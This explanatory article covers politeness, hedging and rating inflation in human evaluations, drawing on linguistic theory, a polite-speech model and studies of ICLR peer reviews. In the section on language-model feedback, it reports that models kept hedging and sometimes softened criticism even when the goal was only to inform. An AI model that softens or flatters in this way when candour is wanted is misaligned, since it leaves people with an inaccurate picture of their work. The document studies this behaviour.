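# Politeness, hedging and grade inflation in written human evaluations

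## What are politeness, hedging and rating inflation?

A written evaluation assesses a piece of work, a person or a product. Examples include a referee's report on a paper, a supervisor's comments on a trainee and a customer's review of a hotel. Evaluators often choose kinder words than their opinion calls for. Linguists study this as politeness, the use of wording that protects the feelings and standing of the people involved. One of the most common forms of politeness is hedging, the use of words like "perhaps" and "a little". Rating inflation is a related problem in which the grades or stars that accompany the text gradually rise over the years while the quality of the work stays the same.

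Suppose a reviewer privately thinks a draft is poor, about a 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but writes that it is "a promising start that could perhaps go a little further" and gives it an overall grade of 5. The judgement is what the evaluator privately thinks, in this case a 2. The tone is how favourable the text sounds to someone who takes the words literally, and a stranger might well guess a 6 from that sentence. The score is the number, grade or star rating that accompanies or replaces the text, in this case the 5.

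Softening here means any choice of words or silence that makes an evaluation sound kinder than the judgement behind it. One form is omission, as when a reviewer notices that the main calculation is wrong but doesn't mention it. Another is the code word, a mild or positive word that insiders read as criticism. "Promising" is a code word if colleagues have learned to hear it as a warning. In *Hedging to save face*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues (2015) found such words in supervisors' reports on first-year hospital residents in Toronto. They interpreted "good", "solid" and "met expectations" as conventional ways of hinting at a weak performance.

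### Face

The reviewer's sentence protects what sociologists and linguists call face, the public self-image a person wants others to respect. The sociologist Erving Goffman, who gave the term its modern sense, defined it in *Interaction Ritual* (1967) as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. He thought that people in conversation usually let each other's claims stand, but that this is a "working" acceptance, in which they pay lip service to judgements they do not share. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided face in two. Positive face is a person's good self-image, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A reviewer who criticises a draft can threaten both by telling the author that the work falls short and that there is more to do.

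The writer can lose face too. A supervisor who condemns a trainee whom everyone else admires looks like a poor judge, and Ginsburg and colleagues interpret many of the hedges in the reports they studied as self-protection. There are several competing theories of why people soften criticism, but the definitions here do not depend on which is right.

### Two families of hedges

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or the writer's commitment to it. Wellner (2023), in *Towards a taxonomy of hedging devices in Standard German*, traces the idea's popularity to a 1972 paper by the linguist George Lakoff, who was interested in how phrases like "sort of" affect membership in a category. It would be odd to call a man of six foot three "sort of tall", because he is plainly tall and the phrase fits people in the middle of the range.

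Most later work uses the classification from *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982), a study of how doctors in a paediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another. The classification divides hedges into two families.

Approximators change the claim. "The argument is somewhat weak" describes a milder weakness than "The argument is weak" does. Prince and colleagues called hedges like "somewhat" adaptors, because they let a word apply to a case it does not quite fit. They called hedges on quantities rounders, as in "about half the references are out of date".

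Shields weaken the writer's commitment to a claim without changing the claim itself. "I think the argument is weak" is a plausibility shield, which introduces some doubt. "The other referees found the argument weak" is an attribution shield, which passes responsibility to someone else.

The difference matters to anyone trying to infer a writer's judgement from the text. Deleting "I think" from a sincere sentence leaves the writer's best guess, but deleting "somewhat" leaves a claim the writer would reject. The families can be hard to tell apart. In an example from Ginsburg and colleagues, a supervisor who describes a resident's knowledge as "a little below average" may mean that the shortfall is small, or may be unwilling to commit to there being a shortfall at all.

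Whether a phrase hedges also depends on the question it answers. *Hedging in discourse*, by the philosopher Peter van Elswyk, starts from the idea that a speaker who makes a plain statement signals knowledge of it, and that a shield such as "I think" suspends that signal. Asked which plant wilted, a person can reply "I don't know. But I think that the monstera wilted." Without "I think", the reply sounds like a contradiction. But if the question was "Do you think that the monstera wilted?", then "I think that the monstera wilted" answers it directly and does not hedge. By the same reasoning, "I think it is weak" may be blunt on a form that asks what the reviewer thinks, and a program that counts every "I think" as a softener will make mistakes on such forms. This is a small example of the effect of elicitation, meaning the question, scale, audience, timing and incentives involved in asking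 for an evaluation.

### Politeness or doubt?

A polite hedge is most easily confused with an honest one, which expresses real uncertainty. Prince and colleagues found a good deal of real uncertainty in the doctors' talk, about the technical side of medicine as well as its ethics and emotions. A referee who writes "there may be an error in the proof" might have found the error and be softening the criticism, or might be unsure because they couldn't follow the proof.

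*Rhetorical Candour* (Lingard, 2026) offers a way to think about the two cases by comparing the writer's commitment to a claim with its warrant, meaning the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind it. Lingard calls a claim muted when the commitment is low but the warrant is strong, as in "Medical school may involve stress and high workload", and politeness is one of the usual reasons for this. When the warrant is weak, a hedge is accurate. So the referee who has found the error is being polite, while the one who got lost is being honest, even though they use identical words. Lingard designed the scheme for authors revising their own papers, who know what evidence they have. An outside reader of an evaluation often doesn't know this, and can then use the scheme to identify what information is missing but not to supply it.

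People can hedge without being in doubt. In *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?*, Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023) report an earlier finding about teenagers tutoring one another in algebra. Tutors who were confident of their skills hedged more when they had little rapport with the pupil, and those pupils attempted and solved more problems.

A hedge is only weak evidence of a bad opinion. Ginsburg and colleagues compared comments on the highest-rated and lowest-rated residents and found hedging in 94% of comments on the low-rated group and 71% of those on the high-rated group. In a sample with equal numbers of comments from each group, a comment with a hedge would have only a 57% chance of being about a low-rated resident. A comment without a hedge is more informative, since about five in six of those would be about a high-rated resident.

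### Leniency, inflation and compression

Rating inflation is a rise over time in the scores that raters give for the same quality. It differs from leniency, which is one rater's habit of scoring above what the performance deserves. A manager who has given 4 out of 5 to work deserving a 3 every year for a decade is lenient, but those scores have not inflated. Scores can also inflate without any rater becoming more lenient, for example when strict managers retire and generous ones replace them.

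Leniency also differs from softening, though both produce high marks. A lenient manager may sincerely believe that the work merits a 4, in which case the score accurately reflects their judgement, but that judgement is too generous.

Rating inflation is hard to tell from real improvement. If a hotel's average rises from 3.8 to 4.3 stars in five years, guests may have become easier to please, or the hotel may have put in new bathrooms. Either change could produce the same ratings, so telling them apart requires a standard that stays fixed. The same judges could score old and new work side by side without knowing the dates, or a researcher could compare the ratings with a measure that the raters do not control, such as an examination whose questions have not changed.

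Compression is the crowding of different judgements into a narrow range of scores or phrases. Ratings can also cluster because the things rated really are alike, as they might be on a course that admits only strong students. Inflation tends to cause compression because scales have a maximum. If raters add a star to everything on a five-star scale, work that used to get 4 and work that used to get 5 both get 5.

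### A measurement model

A simple equation makes it easier to keep these problems apart:

text score = shift + slope × judgement + noise

The text score is the tone of the text expressed as a number, assigned by a human reader or a program. It is different from the score that the evaluator enters on the form. The shift is a fixed amount of kindness or harshness in the text. The slope is how much the text score changes when the judgement changes by one point. Noise is everything else that affects the text score, such as the writer's mood or frequent use of exclamation marks. A perfectly frank writer has a shift of 0, a slope of 1 and no noise.

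A straight line is a simplification, since code words and the ends of the scale bend it, but it is enough to separate four distortions. The table applies each one to four drafts, A to D, which their reviewers privately judge to be worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. It leaves out noise.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank text | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Constant shift (shift 2, slope 1) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
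| Reduced slope (shift 5, slope 0.5) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Shift that varies by writer (3 for A and C, 0 for B and D) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Missing negative texts (nobody writes about A or B) | none | none | 6 | 8 | 7 |

A constant shift is the least harmful. It preserves the order of the drafts and the gaps between them, so a reader who knows about the extra 2 points can subtract them. But it can change decisions that use a fixed threshold. An editor who accepts everything at 6 or above would now accept draft B.

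A reduced slope, which is compression in the text, also preserves the order, but it shrinks the gap between the best and worst drafts from six points to three, so noise is more likely to reverse the order of two drafts. If the noise on each text follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, B and C would be in the right order about 92% of the time with frank texts, but only about 76% of the time with a slope of 0.5. A reader who knows the shift and slope can subtract 5 and double the result, but this also doubles the noise.

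We should expect a reduced slope if people soften bad news more than good, as in the table, where draft A gains 4 points and draft D only 1. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* provides experimental evidence for this general pattern. In the experiment, 62 supervisors of general practitioners in training assessed residents' diagnoses in six fictitious cases. The supervisors used politeness strategies in 50% of their negative feedback and 15% of their positive feedback, and the patient's outcome made no significant difference. The experiment recorded whether politeness was present, so it shows the direction of the effect but not the size of the slope.

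A shift that depends on the person or situation can put things in the wrong order. In the table, a kind reviewer wrote about A and C and a blunt one wrote about B and D, so A looks better than B, and C looks better than D. To correct the order, the reader needs to know each writer's shift, not just the average.

Differences in tone between groups of evaluators can be small. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* describes a language model trained to score the sentiment of notes on medical feedback. Trainees' notes were about 5 percentage points more negative than supervisors' notes, partly because supervisors tended to surround criticism with praise. Trainees may also have thought worse of the performance, and sentiment alone cannot separate a difference in judgement from a difference in phrasing.

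The wording of hedges varies between groups too. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy*, found that Chinese scholars giving academic talks in English used "I think" less and "we see" more than speakers in recordings from the University of Michigan. The study covered lectures and presentations, not evaluations, but scoring texts with "I think" as the standard sign of caution would presumably give inaccurate scores for one of the groups.

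Missing negative texts are the hardest of the four to correct. Every existing text about C and D is frank, yet the average is still 2 points too high, the same average that the constant shift produces. Subtracting 2 would correct the constant shift, but here it would make two accurate texts inaccurate. The existing texts don't show which case applies, so the reader has to find out how many people could have written but did not.

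Assessors also leave criticism out of the feedback they give, both in writing and in conversation. *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* reports a survey in which 23 assessors, just under half of those who responded, had given a trainee some negative assessment in the previous year. Five of the 23 agreed that they had not pointed out all of the weaknesses, and 18 of the 22 who answered a question about emphasising positive things said they had done so to make the trainee feel better. These numbers are small and depend on assessors noticing and admitting what they left out.

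### Reward models

Developers also use human evaluations to train AI systems. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers use reward inference, which means estimating what people value from what they do or say. Commonly, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives every answer a number, so that the answers people prefer tend to get higher numbers. Under the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Further training then pushes the AI system towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Written comments are an attractive addition because they can explain what was wrong with the rejected answer and how badly it failed, while a choice between two answers shows only which one was preferred. People also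 write huge numbers of reviews and comments without being paid. But if a reward model treats the tone of a comment as the writer's judgement, its scores will reflect the writer's politeness as well as their opinion.

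## Why do people soften criticism?

The best-known theory of politeness comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). They studied three unrelated languages, English, Tamil and the Mayan language Tzeltal, and found that speakers of all three build polite sentences in very similar ways. They argue that this is because speakers everywhere have face to protect and reason about how to protect it.

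### Face-threatening acts

A face-threatening act, such as criticism or a request, runs against a person's wish for approval (positive face) or for freedom to act (negative face). Brown and Levinson assume that people talk efficiently unless they have a reason not to, and that concern for face is often that reason.

Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* lists the theory's five options for a speaker, from most to least threatening. In the invented examples below, a reviewer thinks the third chapter of a draft fails.

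1. Say it baldly: "Chapter three doesn't work."
2. Use positive politeness, which stresses closeness or approval: "You write so well that I know you can fix chapter three."
3. Use negative politeness, which gives the other person room: "I may have missed something, but chapter three didn't quite persuade me."
4. Drop a hint that the speaker could later deny: "Chapter three takes on a very hard subject."
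5. Say nothing about chapter three.

Most hedges are negative politeness, code words work like hints, and leaving a criticism out is omission. Brown and Levinson rank negative politeness as safer than positive politeness because friendliness presumes a closeness that the other person may not accept.

Speakers choose a safer option when the threat is bigger, and the theory has a formula for its size:

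weight of the threat = social distance + hearer's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

Suppose we rate social distance, the other person's power and the seriousness of the criticism from 1 to 5 each, then add the ratings. Pointing out a typo to a close friend might come to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and we would tell them bluntly. Telling a head of department we barely know that their new book is mistaken might come to 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, and many people would keep quiet.

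The formula implies that supervisors should be blunter with trainees than trainees are with supervisors. Yet the Toronto supervisors studied by Ginsburg and colleagues hedged in most of their comments about residents. This may be because a bad report threatens a career, which makes the imposition large. But unless researchers measure the imposition separately, the formula can fit almost any result. It is also doubtful that the factors simply add together. Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), in *Should robots be polite?*, cite studies in which power and distance affected politeness in different ways and interacted with mood and gender.

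### Do the same rules hold everywhere?

The main objection to Brown and Levinson's theory is that it treats a Western habit as universal. In the theory, an individual chooses a politeness strategy by weighing advantages and disadvantages. Sachiko Ide and other linguists working on Japanese argue that politeness in Japanese is largely discernment (*wakimae*), or recognising one's place relative to others and using the forms that convention requires. In an example from the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto, repeated by Dimitrova-Galaczi, a Japanese speaker can't say "Today is Saturday" neutrally. The sentence threatens nobody's face, but it still needs an ending such as *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, and each implies a different relationship with the listener. Researchers on Chinese have made similar arguments about social norms, and work on Igbo, a Nigerian language, describes a face that belongs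 to the group.

Leech (2007), in *Politeness*, argues that there is no East-West divide. Drawing on evidence from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English, Leech proposes one general strategy of placing a high value on whatever relates to the other person and a low value on whatever relates to oneself. Languages differ in how far they take this strategy and in what settings. Other linguists propose a compromise in which every language has both obligatory forms and free choices, in different proportions.

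Leech's reply preserves the idea that people tend to soften criticism, but only by leaving largely open how much they soften it. The objection also matters for reading evaluations, because an obligatory honorific shows the writer's standing relative to the reader and almost nothing about the writer's opinion of the work. A program that scored honorifics as softening would therefore measure rank rather than how much the writer had softened the criticism.

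### A model of polite speech

Brown and Levinson's theory does not predict how often a speaker will choose particular words. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model that does. Its speaker wants to inform the listener, to be kind, and to look like someone who cares about both. Each possible utterance gets a total utility:

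total utility = a × informing + b × kindness + c × appearance − cost

The weights a, b and c are how much the speaker cares about each goal. The other terms have exact definitions.

- Informing is ln P(quality | words), the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true quality after hearing the words. It is 0 when the listener is certain of the truth, and negative otherwise.
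- Kindness is the average quality that the listener expects after hearing the words. It doesn't depend on the truth, so a flattering lie scores well.
- Appearance is ln P(φ | words). Here φ is the mix of motives that the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informing, and the probability is the listener's belief that the speaker has that mix.
- Cost rises with the number of words, which counts slightly against phrases with "not".

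The speaker chooses each utterance with a probability proportional to exp(α × total utility). When α is high, the speaker nearly always picks the utterance with the highest utility, and when α is zero, the speaker chooses at random.

All of this depends on what the listener infers, and the model builds its listener in stages. It starts with a literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. A simple speaker then picks words for that literal listener, giving each a utility of φ × informing + (1 − φ) × kindness − cost. Next comes a suspicious listener, who knows that speakers do this and works backwards from the words to the quality and the motives at the same time:

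P(quality, φ | words) ∝ P(words | quality, φ) × P(quality) × P(φ)

The first factor on the right comes from the simple speaker, and the other two are the listener's prior beliefs. The full speaker, from the total utility formula, chooses words for this suspicious listener.

### A worked example

Bob asks Ann about his poem, which Ann privately thinks is poor. Poems can be poor (0), fair (1) or good (2), and Ann can say "terrible", "not terrible" or "amazing". Suppose a literal listener would draw these conclusions:

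| Ann's words | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| "It was amazing" | 2% | 8% | 90% |

Bob thinks that Ann could be one of three types: someone who only informs (φ = 1), someone who is only kind (φ = 0), or someone who does both (φ = 1/3). At first, he has no idea which type she is or how good the poem is. To keep the calculations short, α is 5 and speaking takes no effort.

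A simple speaker who cares only about accuracy calls a poor poem "terrible" over 99% of the time, and one who cares only about the listener's feelings calls it "amazing" 97% of the time. One who cares about both calls it "not terrible" 65% of the time. Bob can therefore use Ann's words to estimate what she cares about. If she says "terrible", he infers an 82% probability that she cares only about accuracy. If she says "amazing", he infers a 54% probability that she cares only about his feelings, and if she says "not terrible", a 53% probability that she cares about both.

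Ann wants to appear both informative and kind. The table gives the value of each goal for a poor poem and the total, weighted by Yoon and colleagues' estimates for people trying to be honest and kind (0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for appearance).

| Ann's words | Informing | Kindness | Appearance | Total | Chance of saying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.72 | −0.93 | 23% |
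| "It wasn't terrible" | −1.26 | 0.75 | −0.63 | −0.71 | 68% |
| "It was amazing" | −1.59 | 1.34 | −1.28 | −1.11 | 9% |

Lying by saying "amazing" does badly because Bob knows that kind people say it about anything. He expects a quality of only 1.34 after hearing it, while a literal listener would expect 1.88. The lie also makes Ann look like a flatterer. If she said "terrible", Bob would learn the quality almost exactly, but she would look heartless.

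Without the appearance goal, no combination of weights on informing and kindness would make "not terrible" Ann's best choice here. She would say "terrible" if she cared mostly about informing and "amazing" if she cared mostly about kindness. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (2025) describes a simpler model with only those two goals, which can also favour "not bad". That works in this example when the listener is literal, as the simple speaker's 65% shows, but a suspicious listener discounts the kindness, so the compromise is no longer the best choice.

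The example also shows compression. Ann would call a fair poem "not terrible" 96% of the time, so even a reader who knew her habits exactly could not tell from the phrase whether a poem was poor or fair. If all three qualities were equally likely beforehand, a poem she called "not terrible" would have a 41% chance of being poor.

### Does the model fit what people say?

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States, recruited online. Each read 12 short scenarios, such as one in which Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. The scenario showed Ann's true opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or both. Participants predicted her reply by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

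When Ann had both goals, participants chose more "wasn't" replies for worse performances, as the model predicts. This pattern was clearly stronger than when she only wanted to inform. It was also stronger than when she only wanted to be kind, but by less, and the 95% interval for that difference came close to zero.

The full model explained 97% of the variance in the choices. A high figure was easy to reach, because participants almost never chose some replies, such as "terrible" for a three-heart poem, and most sensible models predict that. A model with informing and appearance but no separate kindness term explained 96%. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how well each model predicts the data and penalise needless flexibility. The full model did at least 50,000 times better than the next best on this measure. Removing the appearance term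 worsened the model more than removing the kindness term, and only the full model reproduced participants' strong preference for calling zero-heart work "not terrible" or "not bad".

Appearance had the largest estimated weight under all three goals, even though the instructions never mentioned it. The experiment is good evidence that people expect speakers to manage their own image while sparing the listener. It doesn't show that concern for appearance accounts for half of politeness in real conversations, because participants were guessing which of eight replies someone else would give, with no friendship at stake.

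Concern for image can also make people harsher. In the model, a speaker who wants to look honest is more negative than one who only wants to inform, because listeners can't attribute harsh words to kindness. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a whole group could become overly critical in this way. A reviewer who wants to impress an editor may have the same incentive.

### Feedback from language models

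Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the same scenarios to eleven language models. The rank correlation between the models' choices from the eight replies and people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. The best-fitting open model also preferred "wasn't terrible" for bad work when it had to be both honest and kind. The models tended to choose the same reply nearly every time where people varied, and they sometimes kept softening when the goal was only to inform.

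In a second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B) wrote replies in their own words. Another 156 people compared the replies in pairs. They preferred the model's reply to the human's in 66% of trials, and in about 72% when the goal was to inform.

Zhao and Hawkins had two language models label the politeness strategies in the replies, then checked and corrected the labels by hand. Replies from both people and models used more positive politeness as the work got better. People also used less negative politeness, such as hedging, for good work, but the models kept hedging. One person called a two-heart poem "pretty good", while a model's reply praised most of it but included "definitely room for improvement in a few places".

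This difference between people and models was statistically significant but small. On a measure where 0 means two sets of strategies are identical, people and models were 0.023 apart, while replies about zero-heart and three-heart work were 0.286 apart. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

The results also don't show that the models gave better feedback. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the judges picked whichever reply sounded nicer, without paying much attention to the rating and the goal. They also warn that readers could mistake hedged praise for criticism, though they did not test this.

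Only 35 of the 1,248 free replies written by people and models used a negated adjective like "not terrible," the kind Yoon and colleagues studied. Without a menu to restrict them, writers could be kind in other ways. The models often answered low-rated work with a compliment followed by a suggestion, and one person told the writer of a zero-heart poem "You are talented," which praises the poet without judging the poem.

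### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Many people withhold criticism altogether instead of softening it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". People pass on good news more readily than bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude other reasons for silence, such as the recipient's past behaviour towards the messenger or an obvious punishment for speaking.

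People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even to strangers. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, people returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news, except in Madrid. When the message was unimportant, there was no such difference. The finders didn't know the recipients, so it is hard to explain their behaviour by fear of retaliation or a wish to protect a friendship.

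Psychologists disagree about whether people hesitate to give bad news to protect themselves or the recipient. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people that varied whether the news was good or bad and whether the recipient made contact face to face, by text message or by email. People were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news, whichever channel the recipient had used. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern with looking good. An even split would put only about 50 people in each of the six combinations, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between channels. Still, it gives no reason to expect people to be franker when they criticize by email than in a meeting.

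Lumer and Buschmeier interviewed 17 German speakers about why people are polite. Ten mentioned showing respect and five mentioned sparing feelings, but only one mentioned preserving their own image. This seems to conflict with the large weights that the polite-speech model gives to appearance. People may be unaware of managing their image, or unwilling to admit it. They may also decide whether to speak mostly out of concern for the other person, and how to phrase it mostly out of concern for their own image.

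### Lies, retaliation and paperwork

Other motives, such as the wish to be kind, can distort the score as well as the words. In the polite-speech model, a speaker who puts enough weight on kindness calls a poor poem "amazing", and an evaluator with the same aim would presumably give it a high mark too. The model includes only the listener's present feelings, but Yoon and colleagues point out that concern for the listener's future could make honesty kind. We should therefore expect more lies about finished work than about a draft the author can still improve.

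Some people soften criticism out of fear of retaliation rather than kindness. A student may worry that a harsh teaching evaluation will affect their grade, and a host may worry that a guest will answer a bad review with another. This motive should matter only when the person evaluated can find out who wrote the evaluation and can retaliate. If so, hiding the evaluator's identity should change evaluations softened by fear much more than those softened by sympathy.

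Evaluators can inflate scores to save themselves effort, even when they aren't concerned about the other person's feelings. Suppose a form requires a written explanation for any mark below 3 out of 5. A busy supervisor who would otherwise give a 2 can avoid writing the explanation, and perhaps defending it at an appeal, by entering a 3. We would then expect scores to cluster at 3, with short comments that are not especially warm.

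The table sets out what each motive predicts when it acts alone.

| Motive | Text | Score | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting face | Softer | Little change if the person evaluated never sees it | Yes, when the threat is large |
| Reluctance to pass on bad news | Criticism missing | Little change if the form requires one | Yes |
| Kindly meant lie | Softer | Higher | No |
| Fear of retaliation | Softer if the writer is identifiable | Higher if the writer is identifiable | Yes, if taking part is optional |
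| Effort of justifying a low mark | Short, with reasons left out | Higher | Possible, if taking part is optional |

Evaluators often have several of these motives at once, so readers can't tell from a soft comment alone why it was softened. A confidential score sometimes helps. If a reviewer is only protecting the author's face, the text should sound kinder than the score, and a researcher with access to both can measure the gap. But a reviewer who lies out of kindness inflates both, so there may be no gap.

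## Does the text of a peer review match its score?

Peer review is a good place to look for softening, because reviewers often write a report on a paper and also score it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, publishes both, even for papers it rejects. Each paper usually gets three or four reviews, and a senior researcher called an area chair reads them and recommends a decision. Authors see the scores too, so an ICLR score is not a confidential record of the reviewer's judgement, though it leaves less room for tact than a written report does.

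### Predicting decisions from scores and text

Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, collected reviews of more than 30,000 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2025 and compared how well scores and text predict which papers the conference accepted. Wen trained models on the papers from 2022 to 2024 and tested them on those from 2025. Wen counted a paper as rejected if its authors withdrew it after seeing the reviews. By that count, about 68% of the 2025 papers were rejected, so always predicting rejection would be right about 68% of the time.

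The best model that used scores correctly predicted whether a paper was accepted 91% of the time. Predicting acceptance whenever the average score was above 5.8 on the conference's scale of 1 to 10 did almost as well. The best result from text was 81%, by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reading only the reviewers' lists of weaknesses. Simpler programs that learned from word patterns got between 66% and 73%, and some of them did worse than always predicting rejection.

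Wen also examined rejected papers that the models had predicted would be accepted. Their average score was close to the borderline at 5.63, compared with 6.77 and 4.41 for two groups of papers that were easy to predict. Typically, most reviewers were fairly positive and one was strongly against. For example, scores of 8, 6, 6 and 3 have the same average as 6, 6, 6 and 5, but the first set includes a clear vote for rejection. Wen calls this a veto. To show that a low score causes a borderline paper to be rejected, we would also need to know how often accepted papers with averages near 5.6 had one.

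Wen used a list of positive and negative words to measure the sentiment of comments on 33 aspects of a paper, such as originality and writing quality. Even in reviews of rejected papers, positive comments outnumbered negative ones on nearly every aspect, usually making up more than 60%. Wen concludes that reviewers politely hide their objections among compliments, and that this is why text predicts decisions less well than scores do.

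### Is politeness the cause?

Scores have an advantage over review text in predicting decisions, because area chairs use the scores to make those decisions. If a chair accepted every paper with an average score above 5.8, the scores would predict the decisions perfectly, even if reviewers had picked them at random and written frank reports.

Scores may also reflect information that reviewers received after writing their reviews. Authors can reply to reviews, and some reviewers then change their scores. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* that the website hosting the reviews overwrites the original scores. They cite an estimate that 75% to 81% of reviews keep the same score. For the rest, Wen was probably comparing the original review with a revised score.

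The headline figures also come from different kinds of model. The 91% is for a model trained on three years of ICLR decisions, while the 81% is for a language model without that training. Wen's results are a fairer comparison because the same language models were given either scores or text.

| Model | Scores | Full review | Weaknesses only | Strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 74% | 72% | 78% |
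| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 76% | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| Qwen-turbo | 76% | 67% | 73% | 78% |
| Average | 82% | 74% | 75% | 77% |

The average gap is 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on which text the models read. If we favour the text by taking each model's best result from it, the average gap falls to 3 points, and Qwen does better with text than with scores. The language models' results are all whole percentages, possibly because they were rounded or because Wen tested the models on a small sample. If the sample was 100 papers, each figure would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

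The table also allows a rough test of the politeness explanation. If compliments were misleading the models, they should do better when the strengths are left out. Gemini did, but the other three did worse. This is evidence against the idea that praise obscures the criticism, though politeness could still play a part, since reviewers can soften the weaknesses too.

Reviewers also praise papers because the form tells them to. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studied about 4,000 reviews for a 2018 computational linguistics conference, whose form asked for arguments for and against each paper. The conference rejected three-quarters of the papers in the study, yet reviewers gave an average of 1.9 positive arguments and 2.4 negative ones. The positive arguments averaged 22 words and the negative ones 56, so the reviews look fairly balanced by number of arguments but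 quite critical by length.

Counting positive and negative words also misses how serious an objection is. The sentence "The paper is clear, original and well motivated, but the main theorem is false" contains three compliments and one criticism, yet it states a serious objection directly. The result depends on the method too. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), which plotted the words in reviews by frequency and sentiment, found that human reviewers' vocabulary leaned distinctly negative.

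Some of the praise is presumably sincere. ICLR accepts about a third of its papers, so it has to reject many that reviewers think are decent. A score of 5 means only "marginally reject", and a reviewer who gives it may well have more good things to say than bad.

Politeness also differs from positive sentiment. "I'm afraid I couldn't follow the proof" is polite and negative, while "Congratulations on rediscovering linear regression" is rude and contains a positive word. Wen cites PolitePeer, a dataset that Bharti and colleagues published in 2023 to measure how polite peer reviews are, which could help with this distinction. But even a perfect measure of politeness would not show how much softer a review is than the reviewer's judgement, because we would also need to know the judgement.

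### A test that would isolate politeness

A simple improvement would be to predict each reviewer's score from that reviewer's text, which would remove the area chair's decision from the comparison. This would still not detect any politeness that had affected the score.

An experiment could provide better evidence. Reviewers would first give the researchers a confidential rating of the paper and a list of its flaws in order of seriousness. The researchers would then tell a random half of the reviewers that the authors would read their reports, and the other half that only the editor would. All the reviewers would use the same form. Readers who did not know the ratings or the intended audience would then estimate each reviewer's judgement from the report alone.

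Suppose that for papers with a confidential rating of 3 out of 10, readers guessed 3.5 from reports for the editor and 5 from reports for the authors. Reviewers would then have softened their reports for the authors by 1.5 points. If readers made the same guesses from both kinds of report for papers rated 8, guesses from the reports for the authors would also rise less steeply with the confidential rating, because reviewers softened bad news more than good. The lists of flaws would show which flaws each reviewer had left out.

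### Hedging and confidence

ICLR also asks reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolute certainty). This should help to separate hedging out of politeness from hedging out of doubt, because reviewers who hedge out of doubt should hedge less when they are confident.

In *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025) analysed about 34,000 reviews from ICLR and several conferences on language processing. They trained a program to recognise hedged sentences. It was right 88% of the time on sentences it had not seen, compared with about 74% for always answering "not hedged". They then used a list of 378 hedge words to filter out mistakes. The last column below is calculated from their averages, which they rounded to whole sentences.

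| Reviewer's confidence | Words per review | Sentences | Hedged sentences | Share hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 2 | 354 | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| 3 | 435 | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 492 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 511 | 27 | 5 | 19% |

Confident reviewers wrote more hedged sentences, but only because they wrote longer reviews. Roughly one sentence in six was hedged, whatever the reviewer's confidence. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reviews and confidence scores are highly consistent, but if hedges mostly expressed doubt, confident reviewers would probably have hedged a smaller share of their sentences. A constant share is what we would expect if many of the hedges were polite. Confident reviewers also had more criticism to soften, as 71% of the opinions in their hedged sentences were negative, compared with 61% for the least confident reviewers.

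The measurements are too crude to settle the matter. The list of hedge words includes "can", "should" and "clear", so an instruction such as "The authors should cite earlier work" could count as a hedge. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the words don't hedge in context, and that reviewers can hedge without using any word on the list.

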